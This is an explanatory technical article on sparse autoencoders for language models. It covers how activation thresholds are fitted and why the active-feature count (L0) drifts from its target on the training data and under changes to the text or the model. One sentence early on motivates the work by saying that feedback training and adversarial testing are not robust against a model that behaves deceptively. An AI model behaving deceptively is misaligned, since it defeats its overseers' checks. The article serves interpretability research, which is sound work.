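# Activation thresholds and active-feature counts in sparse autoencoders when the data change

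## What do the threshold and the active-feature count of a sparse autoencoder mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many SAEs leave out any direction that scores below a threshold. The number of directions left, usually averaged over a body of text, is the active-feature count, or L0. Researchers choose a count for training and fit the threshold on one body of data. On other data, the same threshold can leave a different number of directions active.

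A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its internal state for each token at a given layer is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2 Small, an openly available model with 124 million parameters that is often used in SAE research, each activation has 768 numbers. SAEs for language models often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

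Reading those 768 numbers one at a time reveals little. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model encodes human-understandable abstractions as directions in the space of activations, and that there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions. If so, the directions overlap, and a researcher has to learn them from data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives a safety reason for this work: training on human feedback and adversarial testing both work on a model's behaviour, and neither is robust against a model that behaves deceptively.

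Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write an SAE as two functions. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of latent values, and the decoder turns that list into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

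Here $\mathbf{x}$ has $D$ numbers and the SAE has $M$ hidden units, called latents, with $M$ much larger than $D$. The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows and $D$ columns, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ adds one offset per latent. The activation function $\sigma$ makes $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ a list of $M$ non-negative values, only a few of them non-zero. The decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ has $D$ rows and $M$ columns, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is an offset of $D$ numbers, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of latent $i$, and the latent adds its value $f_i$ times that direction to the reconstruction.

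A latent, also called a feature, is active on a token when $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) treats a latent as a candidate for analysis that may not match a concept, despite the name "feature".

Before $\sigma$ acts, each latent has a raw score, its pre-activation:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

The threshold $\theta_i$ is the value that the pre-activation of latent $i$ must exceed for the latent to be active. Some SAEs have one threshold for all latents and others have one for each. For any SAE with thresholds, the count on a token is

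$$L_0(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(\mathbf{x}) - \theta_i)$$

where $H$ is the step function, equal to one for positive arguments and zero for negative ones. The thresholds in this formula stay put after training. The pre-activations arrive fresh with every token.

Researchers want the count low because a person can inspect a sum of thirty directions but not a sum of ten thousand. They also want $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that these aims conflict because, for a given training method and number of latents, a sparser description typically reconstructs the activation less well. An SAE's reconstruction error is therefore hard to judge without knowing its L0.

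### Four activation rules on one table

SAEs differ in how $\sigma$ picks the survivors. The table below holds made-up pre-activations for three tokens and five latents, A to E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Token 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

**ReLU** sets negative values to zero and passes the rest unchanged, so its threshold is zero. It keeps eleven of the fifteen values, and latent A counts as active on token 3 (at 0.1) just as it does on token 2 (at 2.1). Training keeps the count down indirectly by adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error. This penalty is a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values.

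Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy model to show how ReLU produces false positives. A latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low when the feature is absent, but the low values can still be positive, and ReLU keeps them. Training could lower the latent's offset until these values turn negative. Subtracting 0.75 from latent A on every token would remove the 0.1 on token 3, but it would also cut the 2.1 on token 2 to 1.35 and worsen the reconstruction.

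**TopK** keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero. The rule goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which tested it on small image datasets. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to the activations of GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. With $k = 2$, every token in the table has two active latents. TopK has no fixed threshold, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' pre-activations on that token. Latent B is active on token 1 with a pre-activation of 0.3, while latent D is set to zero on token 2 with 1.1. If latent B's pre-activation on token 2 had been 1.0, D would have been active there with the same 1.1.

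(There is a small catch. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU after TopK, so a token with fewer than $k$ positive scores has fewer than $k$ active latents. With $k = 4$, token 1 would have only three. They report that the $k$ largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$.)

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces **BatchTopK**, which pools the pre-activations of a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $k \times n$ largest. With $k = 2$ and three tokens, it keeps six values, and the cutoff falls between 0.8 and 0.7. Token 2 has four active latents, and the other tokens have one each.

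**JumpReLU**, the rule that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed for SAEs, sets a pre-activation to zero if it is below the latent's own threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The SAE learns these thresholds during training, along with its weights. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for latent A, 1.0 for B, 1.0 for C, 0.4 for D and 0.6 for E. Latent C's pre-activation of 0.8 on token 2 is then set to zero, while latent D's pre-activation of 0.5 on token 3 is kept. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues for allowing different thresholds because there is no reason for every latent to have the same one.

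| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | A, B, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, E | 3.67 |
| TopK, k = 2 | A, B | A, B | B, E | 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | A | A, B, C, D | B | 2 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds as above | A | A, B, D | B, D, E | 2.33 |

TopK fixes the number of active features for each token, and BatchTopK fixes the total for each batch. ReLU and JumpReLU fix neither, so their counts depend on the data.

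With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on which other tokens share the batch, as *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes. If token 2 in the table were replaced with a weaker one that scores 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.2, BatchTopK would still keep six values, so it would include lower scores than before. Token 1 would gain latent B and token 3 would gain D and E, although their own scores would be unchanged.

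To remove this dependence, Bussmann and colleagues replace BatchTopK with JumpReLU at inference. They use a single threshold for all latents, estimated from the smallest values that BatchTopK kept in a number of batches. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 keeps exactly the six values that BatchTopK originally chose. With the weaker token 2, the same threshold keeps only two values in total, an average of 0.67 per token instead of the intended 2. Each token's result no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch, but the average number of active latents is no longer fixed.

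### Target L0 and realised L0

The target L0 is the average active-feature count chosen for training. The realised L0 is the average count measured on a stated dataset, using the SAE's activation rule at inference.

A TopK SAE that keeps its TopK rule at inference activates its target number of features, $k$, on any data, except in the rare case when fewer than $k$ scores are positive. The active-feature count can also differ from the target by choice. Makhzani and Frey got slightly better classification by keeping somewhat more than $k$ units at test time, with the multiple of $k$ chosen on validation data.

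For a BatchTopK SAE, $k$ is the target number of active features, and the realised count has to be measured. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports both counts for SAEs on CLIP, a model that processes images and text. With a target of 20, the realised count at one layer ranged from 19.4 to 22.9 across SAEs of different sizes. The paper attributes such differences to replacing the batch rule with thresholds.

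ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have no setting that directly fixes the number of active features. People training them choose a penalty coefficient, measure the resulting L0, and adjust the coefficient if L0 is off target. Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to match L0 targets of 16, 32 and 64 for JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small. They consider this search a drawback of JumpReLU, and note that it had led earlier studies to compare SAEs with noticeably different counts.

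The number of active latents can also vary widely around the average. One BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined had a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of each text, where the activation contains little information. BatchTopK is designed to allow this variation, so a typical token may not have the target number of active latents even when the realised L0 equals the target.

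### New text and changed models

A model's activations depend on its input text and its parameters. The SAE takes only these activations as input, so a change in either the text or the parameters can move the SAE's pre-activations relative to its thresholds. Both changes count as distribution shift, meaning a difference between the activations used to fit the SAE and those it receives later.

Suresh and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the text. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typos, and then added typos to a growing share of the words in its input. With a typo in every word, the input activated nearly 30% more distinct latents on average than clean text did, at the one layer for which they report this figure. They counted each latent once however many tokens it fired on, so the figure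 does not measure a change in L0 per token. They used only ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and left out TopK and BatchTopK, because the experiment needed a count that could vary.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, held the evaluation text fixed and changed the model. They trained two open language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five rounds, each time on text generated by the model's previous version. After each round, they applied the original, unaltered SAE and measured L0 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Any further training can change a model's activations, so they also trained a control on real text for the same number of steps. In Pythia-160M, the gap in L0 between the self-trained model and its control grew over the rounds for every SAE they tried, both JumpReLU and BatchTopK.

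The text and the model can change at the same time, for example when someone trains an SAE on a base model's activations on web pages and then applies it to a chat version of the model in conversation. A single L0 figure from the conversation can't show how much of the difference in L0 is due to the text and how much to the model. Separating the two effects would require running both models on both kinds of text.

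### Thirty-two latents, then forty-one

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on versions of GPT-2 Small. Each SAE has 12,288 latents for 768-dimensional activations and a target L0 of 32, so on average one latent in 384 is active on a token. The training data were 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. Elimadi also reports reconstruction error with a fixed threshold in place of the batch rule.

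Suppose a hospital researcher runs such an SAE on discharge notes, with the model and the threshold unchanged, and measures an average of 41 active latents. (The notes and the 41 are invented; the rest of the set-up is Elimadi's.) This average alone can't distinguish between two explanations. The notes may contain more of what the latents describe, or weak scores that stayed just under the threshold on web pages may now pass it and add nine latents of noise to every token.

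The higher count also makes it harder to compare SAEs. A TopK SAE with the same target would still have 32 active latents on the notes, because its rule fixes that number. If the BatchTopK SAE reconstructs the notes better, its extra latents may be the only reason. The researcher could raise the threshold until the count returns to 32, but that number was chosen for web pages and may be wrong for discharge notes.

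## How is the threshold fitted, and does it meet its target on familiar data?

A BatchTopK SAE has no fixed threshold while it trains, because each batch has its own cutoff. Bussmann and colleagues average these cutoffs to get the single threshold for inference:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\left[\min\{z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) \mid z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) > 0\}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is a batch of activations, and $z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X})$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ after BatchTopK has set all but the largest $k \times n$ values to zero. The term in square brackets is therefore the smallest value kept in one batch. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. With 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, such a batch has about 50 million values, and the smallest one kept is the 131,072nd largest.

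The formula does not include the number of latents that pass the resulting threshold. Whether that number equals $k$ depends on how much the cutoffs vary between batches.

Training code often computes the average as it goes along. In code that Stevens has published, each training batch nudges a stored threshold towards that batch's smallest surviving value:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - m)\,\theta + m \cdot \min\{z_{i,j} \mid z_{i,j} > 0\}$$

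The momentum $m$ sets how quickly old batches lose weight in the average. Overcomplete, an SAE library from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, also keeps a running threshold, with a default momentum of 0.9. In evaluation mode, the library applies the stored threshold instead of selecting the top values.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a decay of 0.999, so each new batch has a weight of one in a thousand and the average reflects roughly the last thousand batches. At about 2,048 tokens a batch, that is about 2 million of the run's 500 million tokens. If the 0.9 in Overcomplete is the weight on the old value, as is usual, its average reflects only about ten batches.

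A threshold computed as a running average that starts at zero, as the one in Stevens's code appears to, is too low at first and lets too many latents through. With a decay of 0.999, it reaches only 63% of its final level after 1,000 batches. Luo and colleagues train for 244,140 steps, so the starting value has no effect on their result. A running average also includes cutoffs from slightly older versions of the encoder, but this matters little if the learning rate falls to zero by the end of training.

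This conversion was still in use in 2026. Luo and colleagues select features with exact BatchTopK during training and replace it with one fixed threshold at inference, both for their new architecture and for the BatchTopK-based SAEs they compare it with. They describe the thresholded form as equivalent to the batch rule, but the counts they report show that it is only approximately equivalent. Elimadi, also in 2026, reports results with a fixed threshold for SAEs on GPT-2 Small.

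### Converting a finished TopK SAE

A TopK SAE can keep its original rule after training, since the rule doesn't depend on other tokens. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless replaced it with a threshold in *Llama Scope*. They trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, covering every layer and sublayer with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. After training, they gave each SAE a single threshold, chosen so that $K$ latents are active on average across the training distribution.

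One way to get an average of $K$ active latents per token is to collect the pre-activations of all $M$ latents on $N$ tokens, sort them from largest to smallest, and put the threshold just below the value at rank $K \times N$. The threshold is then a quantile of the pooled values, with a fraction $K/M$ of them above it. An average of cutoffs can be close to this quantile, but it is a different number.

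He and colleagues give two reasons for training with a preset count and then switching to a threshold. The preset count lets a researcher choose the L0 and watch the reconstruction error fall during training. The threshold is then applied to each latent separately, so a latent no longer stays at zero merely because others on the same token are stronger. However, the SAE uses a different activation rule after training, which also complicates comparisons between architectures.

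A single threshold only makes sense if all latents are on the same scale. A latent with a value of 3 and a decoder direction of length 2 adds as much to the reconstruction as one with a value of 6 and a direction of length 1, but a threshold of 4 would remove only the first. He and colleagues therefore select latents by the product of value and length during training. After training, they rescale every direction to length 1 and adjust the encoder to match. They also undo the input normalisation, and this multiplies all pre-activations by a constant. The threshold has to be in these final units. Rescaling the encoder without rescaling the threshold will change the number of active features, even on the data used to fit the threshold.

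The average also depends on which tokens are counted as part of the training distribution. He et al. leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a document, and Luo et al. leave out the start position. Start tokens can have very few active latents, so including them can lower the average slightly even when the text is the same. For example, if one token in 128 is a start token with a single active latent, the other tokens must average 32.2 for the overall mean to be 32.

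### Learning one threshold per latent

JumpReLU SAEs have no conversion step, because training adjusts the thresholds together with the weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, L_0(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L0 penalty, $\lambda$ times the number of latents active on the token, so each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss regardless of its value. The older L1 penalty increases with the values of the active latents, so it pushes those values down and harms the reconstruction.

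Gradient descent changes each parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a small change to a threshold usually leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a latent's pre-activation on some token is 0.8 and its threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.51. The latent is active before and after, so the loss on that token stays the same. The loss changes only if the threshold crosses the pre-activation, and then it jumps. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, and ordinary training would never move the threshold.

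Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by looking at the average loss over all tokens. When a threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.51, a small share of tokens will have a pre-activation between the two numbers, and the average changes smoothly. They derive its slope exactly:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(\theta_i)\,\left(\bar{I}_i - \lambda\right)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of latent $i$'s pre-activations at its threshold, that is, how often they fall very close to it. $I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error grows when the latent switches off on a token where it only just passed the threshold, and $\bar{I}_i$ is its average over such tokens. For one token, $I_i$ is $2\theta_i$ times the dot product of the latent's decoder direction and the error vector $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Raising the threshold past these tokens adds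 an average of $\bar{I}_i$ per token to the reconstruction error and removes $\lambda$ per token from the sparsity penalty. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\bar{I}_i$, the slope is negative and the threshold goes up.

Each latent's threshold stops moving when a borderline activation improves the reconstruction by exactly $\lambda$ on average over the training data. This condition does not include the target L0, so the number of active latents depends on where the $M$ thresholds separately settle.

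To use the formula, training has to estimate it from a batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this with straight-through estimators, a technique for training through a step that has no useful slope. The SAE applies the real jump when it computes its output. When training works backwards to find slopes, it substitutes an invented one. For the step function, the substitute is

$$-\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\left(\frac{\pi_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

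where $K$ is a bump centred on zero and $\varepsilon$, the bandwidth, is its width. With the rectangular bump that they use, the slope is $-1/\varepsilon$ if the pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and zero otherwise. The substitute slope for the JumpReLU function is the same expression times $\theta_i$. For a batch of $N$ tokens, the calculation then comes down to one sum per threshold: add up $I_i - \lambda$ over the tokens whose pre-activation lies in that window, and divide by $N\varepsilon$.

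Although the slope on each token is invented, the batch average is a kernel density estimate of the exact slope. It uses the tokens in a narrow window to estimate what happens at the threshold.

A narrow window catches few tokens and gives noisy estimates, but a wide one includes tokens that are not really borderline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a width of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for activations with a mean square of one, though they suspect there are more principled ways to choose it. At this width, if a latent's density at the threshold is 0.05, a batch of 4,096 tokens has on average only 0.2 tokens in the window, so about four batches in five give that latent's threshold no signal.

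The L0 penalty provides no gradient for the encoder and decoder weights either. It adjusts only the thresholds, while the weights train only to reconstruct the activations. The weights in TopK training also train only for reconstruction, but a selection rule, rather than thresholds, limits the number of active features.

### Steering the count towards a target

Because $\lambda$ is a penalty per latent, the same value gives different counts on different models. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.02 for a count of 16, five times the coefficient they used on GPT-2 Small. Anthropic's interpretability researchers published settings on the Transformer Circuits Thread that raise the coefficient linearly from zero over the entire run, with 20 as a reasonable final value. Under that schedule, the penalty reaches full strength only at the last step, so a count taken halfway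 through is a poor guide to the final one.

One response is to write the target into the loss. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the distance from a target:

$$\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

Before weighting, a count 10% above or below the target adds 0.01, and a count of twice the target adds 1.

Because of its shape, this penalty should let the count settle somewhat above the target. The penalty's slope is zero at the target, where extra latents usually still improve the reconstruction, so the thresholds will keep falling until the slope is steep enough to balance that gain. Baker and Li's ordinary JumpReLU SAEs did overshoot, averaging 269.5 active latents against a target of 256, although the paper does not test this explanation.

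Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, keep the usual penalty and adjust its coefficient automatically. Their benchmark consists of synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, which lets them check what an SAE has learned. To compare architectures at equal L0, they added a controller that works like a thermostat. After each batch it does the following:

- It updates a running average of the L0, with a weight of 0.99 on the old value.
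- If this average is above the target, it raises the coefficient by a small percentage, and if it is below, it lowers the coefficient.
- The size of the change depends on the relative error and never exceeds 0.03%. For a count 10% off target it is about 0.023%.
- If the count is already moving towards the target, it makes only a hundredth of that change, to avoid overshooting.

At full speed the controller takes about 2,300 batches to double the coefficient, and a training run has about 195,000. It keeps changing the coefficient as long as the count differs from its target, whereas the squared penalty settles at a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the controller gives precisely matched counts. They used it for JumpReLU and L1 SAEs at targets from 15 to 45, and set $k$ directly for BatchTopK.

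They still had to choose a bandwidth, even with automatic tuning. They trained JumpReLU with the bandwidth and starting threshold both set to 1.0, on activations with an average length of 28. That bandwidth is a thousand times the one Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, although the scale of the data also differs between the two studies.

### An illustration with two kinds of batch

Averaging the cutoffs can miss the target even when the data stay exactly the same. The following example is an illustration with invented distributions.

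An SAE has 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, so BatchTopK keeps one value in 512. Half of all batches have pre-activations that follow an exponential distribution with scale 0.9, and the other half follow one with scale 1.1. (Think of batches of short messages and batches of dense technical prose.) In a batch with scale $s$, the share of values above a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/s}$. Setting this share to 1/512 gives the batch's own cutoff:

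$$t_s = s \ln 512 \approx 6.24\,s$$

The cutoffs are 5.61 and 6.86, and their average is 6.24. Applying that average to both kinds of batch gives

$$16{,}384 \times e^{-6.24/0.9} \approx 16 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 16{,}384 \times e^{-6.24/1.1} \approx 56$$

active latents per token. The mean is 36, which is 13% above the target. The errors don't cancel because the count responds unevenly. In the weaker batches the averaged threshold is 0.62 too high and removes 16 latents. In the stronger ones it is 0.62 too low and adds 24.

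A threshold from the pooled data avoids this. It solves

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 16{,}384 \times \left(e^{-\theta/0.9} + e^{-\theta/1.1}\right) = 32$$

and comes out at 6.37.

| Rule | Threshold | Count, scale 0.9 | Count, scale 1.1 | Mean count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK itself | 5.61 or 6.86 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Average of the cutoffs | 6.24 | 16 | 56 | 36 |
| Pooled data | 6.37 | 14 | 50 | 32 |

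The pooled threshold is fitted to give an average of 32 active latents across the two kinds of batch, but neither kind has 32 on its own. With this fixed threshold, one kind has three and a half times as many active latents as the other, whereas BatchTopK gave both the same number during training.

The example depends on whole batches differing from each other. If every batch contained an equal mix of the two kinds, all cutoffs would be close to 6.37 and averaging them would do no harm. The excess also shrinks quickly as batches become more alike. With scales of 0.99 and 1.01, the averaged threshold gives a mean of 32.04. This is a reason to shuffle tokens from many documents before forming batches. He and colleagues do so because activations from the same document resemble each other.

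### Counts on the training corpus

Luo and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They trained four types of SAE with $k = 20$ on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and measured L0 on text from the same source. Three of the types already existed, and the fourth was their own Persistent SAE, which gives each latent a memory that carries over from token to token. The figures below count the latents active on a single token, before the memory takes effect.

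| SAE type | Tokens in a training batch | L0 on Pythia-160M | L0 on Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | Shuffled individually | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| Matryoshka | Shuffled individually | 19.3 | 19.9 |
| Temporal | Adjacent pairs | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Persistent | Runs of 256 | 22.3 | 22.6 |

(A Matryoshka SAE contains a smaller SAE among its own latents, and a Temporal SAE trains some of its latents to stay steady across neighbouring tokens.)

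Six of the eight counts fall short of 20, by between 0.5% and 5%. The two-batch example can't explain these shortfalls, since it produces an excess. Luo and colleagues give no reason for them, but a small error in the threshold from any source would be enough to cause them.

The Persistent SAE exceeds its target of 20 active latents by 12% and 13%. Its training batches of about 2,048 tokens each contain only eight runs of text, so they can easily differ from one another, and averaging cutoffs across such batches gives too many active latents. This may explain the excess, but the SAE's different architecture could also contribute. One way to test the explanation would be to fit a pooled threshold to the same trained SAE. The SAEs on CLIP missed the same target by similar amounts.

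A fixed threshold fitted in the usual way can therefore miss its target L0 by several percent even when the text and model stay the same. A researcher who measures 22 active latents on new data needs to know the count on the old data before attributing a difference from the target to the change in data.

### Noise added during training

Baker and Li found much larger misses in SAEs trained with random noise. They studied variational SAEs, which add a random amount to each latent's pre-activation before selecting the active latents. They hoped the noise would lead to more general features. The experiments used a single-layer language model and SAEs with 2,048 latents and a target L0 of 256. The JumpReLU versions had the squared penalty on distance from the target, so they were explicitly trained to reach 256.

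| Starting noise scale | Realised L0 | Difference from 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.607 | 121.7 | −52% |
| 0.368 | 202.7 | −21% |
| 0.223 | 331.4 | +29% |
| 0.174 | 319.4 | +25% |
| 0.135 | 268.1 | +5% |
| No noise | 269.5 | +5% |

Each figure for a noisy SAE is an average over 13 training runs, or five at a noise scale of 0.174. At four smaller scales, down to 0.05, the count stayed between 269 and 271.

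Baker and Li explain the two low counts by saying that the noise pushes pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty can lower the thresholds to compensate. They offer no separate explanation for the overshoot. One possibility is that noise also lifts latents over their thresholds. Because there are seven inactive latents for every active one at the target count, upward crossings could outnumber downward ones at moderate noise.

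Baker and Li added the noise during training and measured the count under the same noise, with the language model unchanged, so their experiment does not test distribution shift. Ordinary JumpReLU SAEs don't have this noise, so the 52% shortfall should not be used to estimate theirs. The experiment does show that a learned threshold can miss an explicit target by a wide margin when something disturbs its training. Baker and Li tested only one small model at one layer, and they label the noise sweep exploratory.

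TopK SAEs still had 256 active latents under the same noise, because their rule fixes the count, but the noise changed which latents were active. At the highest noise level, two passes over the same token produced sets of active latents that overlapped hardly more than random sets would. The pre-activations near the cutoff are very close together. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the median gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001, much smaller than the weakest noise, which had a scale of 0.05. Such small gaps also make the number of active latents sensitive to the exact value of a fixed threshold. If neighbouring gaps are of similar size, moving the threshold by 0.001 would add or remove up to ten latents on a token.

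Because the SAEs missed their target counts, Baker and Li nearly drew the wrong conclusion about whether more stable selection goes with better reconstruction. Across all ten noise levels, JumpReLU SAEs with more stable selections also reconstructed the activations better, with a correlation of 0.96. But the SAEs at the noisiest settings had far fewer active latents, and an SAE with 122 reconstructs worse than one with 270, regardless of which latents it selects. When Baker and Li compared only the seven noise levels with counts between 240 and 320, the correlation was −0.55.

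## Why does a fixed threshold give a different count on other data?

Even on data like that used to fit it, a threshold can give an active-feature count several percent off target. On other data, the threshold stays fixed but the pre-activations change, so the count can move much further from the target. The change in the average count per input is the sum, over all features, of the change in how often each feature's pre-activation exceeds the threshold.

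Averaged over the tokens of a dataset $D$, each step function in the formula for L0 becomes a probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_D[L_0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_D[H(\pi_i - \theta_i)] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} P_D(\pi_i > \theta_i)$$

Each term on the right is a latent's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active. The average count is the sum of all the firing rates. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an average of 32 active has a mean firing rate of one token in 512. The formula holds whether or not latents tend to fire together, because averages add up either way. (Firing together only affects how much the count varies between tokens.)

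The encoder weights and thresholds are the same for every dataset, so a difference in count between two datasets is the sum of the changes in the latents' firing rates. Some rates can rise while others fall, so the total can stay at 32 even if many latents fire much more or less often than before.

### Values just below the threshold

Suppose every threshold rises by a small amount $\delta$. A latent stops firing on the tokens where its pre-activation lay between the old threshold and the new one. The share of such tokens is about $\delta$ times the density of its pre-activations at the threshold, so

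$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_D[L_0]}{d\delta} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(\theta_i)$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same density to train JumpReLU thresholds. The density also matters after training, because adding $\delta$ to every pre-activation has the same effect on the count as subtracting $\delta$ from every threshold. The sum of densities therefore measures how sensitive the count is to a small change in the data.

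Two SAEs with the same L0 on the training data can gain very different numbers of active latents when the data change. Suppose both average 32 active latents, but the pre-activation densities at the threshold sum to 100 in one and to 5 in the other. If new data raise all pre-activations by 0.05, the first SAE gains about 5 active latents on average and the second gains about 0.25.

Most of the risk of a changed count comes from latents below the threshold. With an average of 32 active latents out of 16,384, there are 511 inactive latents for every active one, so even a small fraction of them close to the threshold is a large number. If the density of pre-activations falls as their value increases, as it does in the tail of most distributions, more values lie just below the threshold than just above it. A disturbance that moves values up and down equally often will then move more latents above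 the threshold than below it.

Training does little to move pre-activations away from the region just below the threshold. A latent's encoder weights usually receive no gradient from a token on which the latent is inactive, so under a threshold of 0.50, a pre-activation of 0.49 has the same effect on the weights as one of −3. A latent just below the threshold isn't counted as active on the training data, but its pre-activation may be slightly higher on new data, which would add an active feature to the count.

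### Four ways the data can move the count

Write $\mathbf{w}_i$ for latent $i$'s row of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ for its offset. The latent fires when

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} > \theta_i - b_i$$

New text or a changed model can affect the left side in four ways, often several at once.

**Larger or smaller activations.** If every activation grows by a factor $c$, the condition becomes $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} > (\theta_i - b_i)/c$ in terms of the old activations. If a latent's threshold is above its offset, larger activations can only raise its firing rate and smaller ones can only reduce it. The effect is reversed if the offset is above the threshold, because the latent then fires unless $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is sufficiently negative, and larger activations make negative values more negative. Since latents in a sparse dictionary are mostly off, larger activations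 usually raise the count.

**A shifted mean.** Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split a pre-activation, with offsets at zero, into a constant and a varying part:

$$\pi_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation. If the mean moves by $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, latent $i$'s pre-activation moves by $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}$ on every token, whatever the token contains. Latents aligned with the shift fire more often and latents pointing the other way fire less often. The count can therefore go either way.

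Simon and colleagues studied why some SAEs have many latents that never fire. They measured the relative size of the constant part by $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. This ratio is below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts molecular structures. For an untrained SAE with a threshold of zero, they derived that a fraction $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of latents will stay off on all 100,000 tokens, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about one latent in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the measured share of such latents was 0.82.

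Their offset is present from the start of training, so the result doesn't measure distribution shift. The directions in a trained encoder are also no longer random. But the algebra is the same if the offset appears later, and a large offset could leave some latents always on and others always off.

**Concepts that are more or less common.** Suppose a latent stands for a concept that is present on a share $q$ of tokens. It fires on a share $h$ of the tokens with the concept and, by mistake, on a share $f$ of those without it. Its firing rate is

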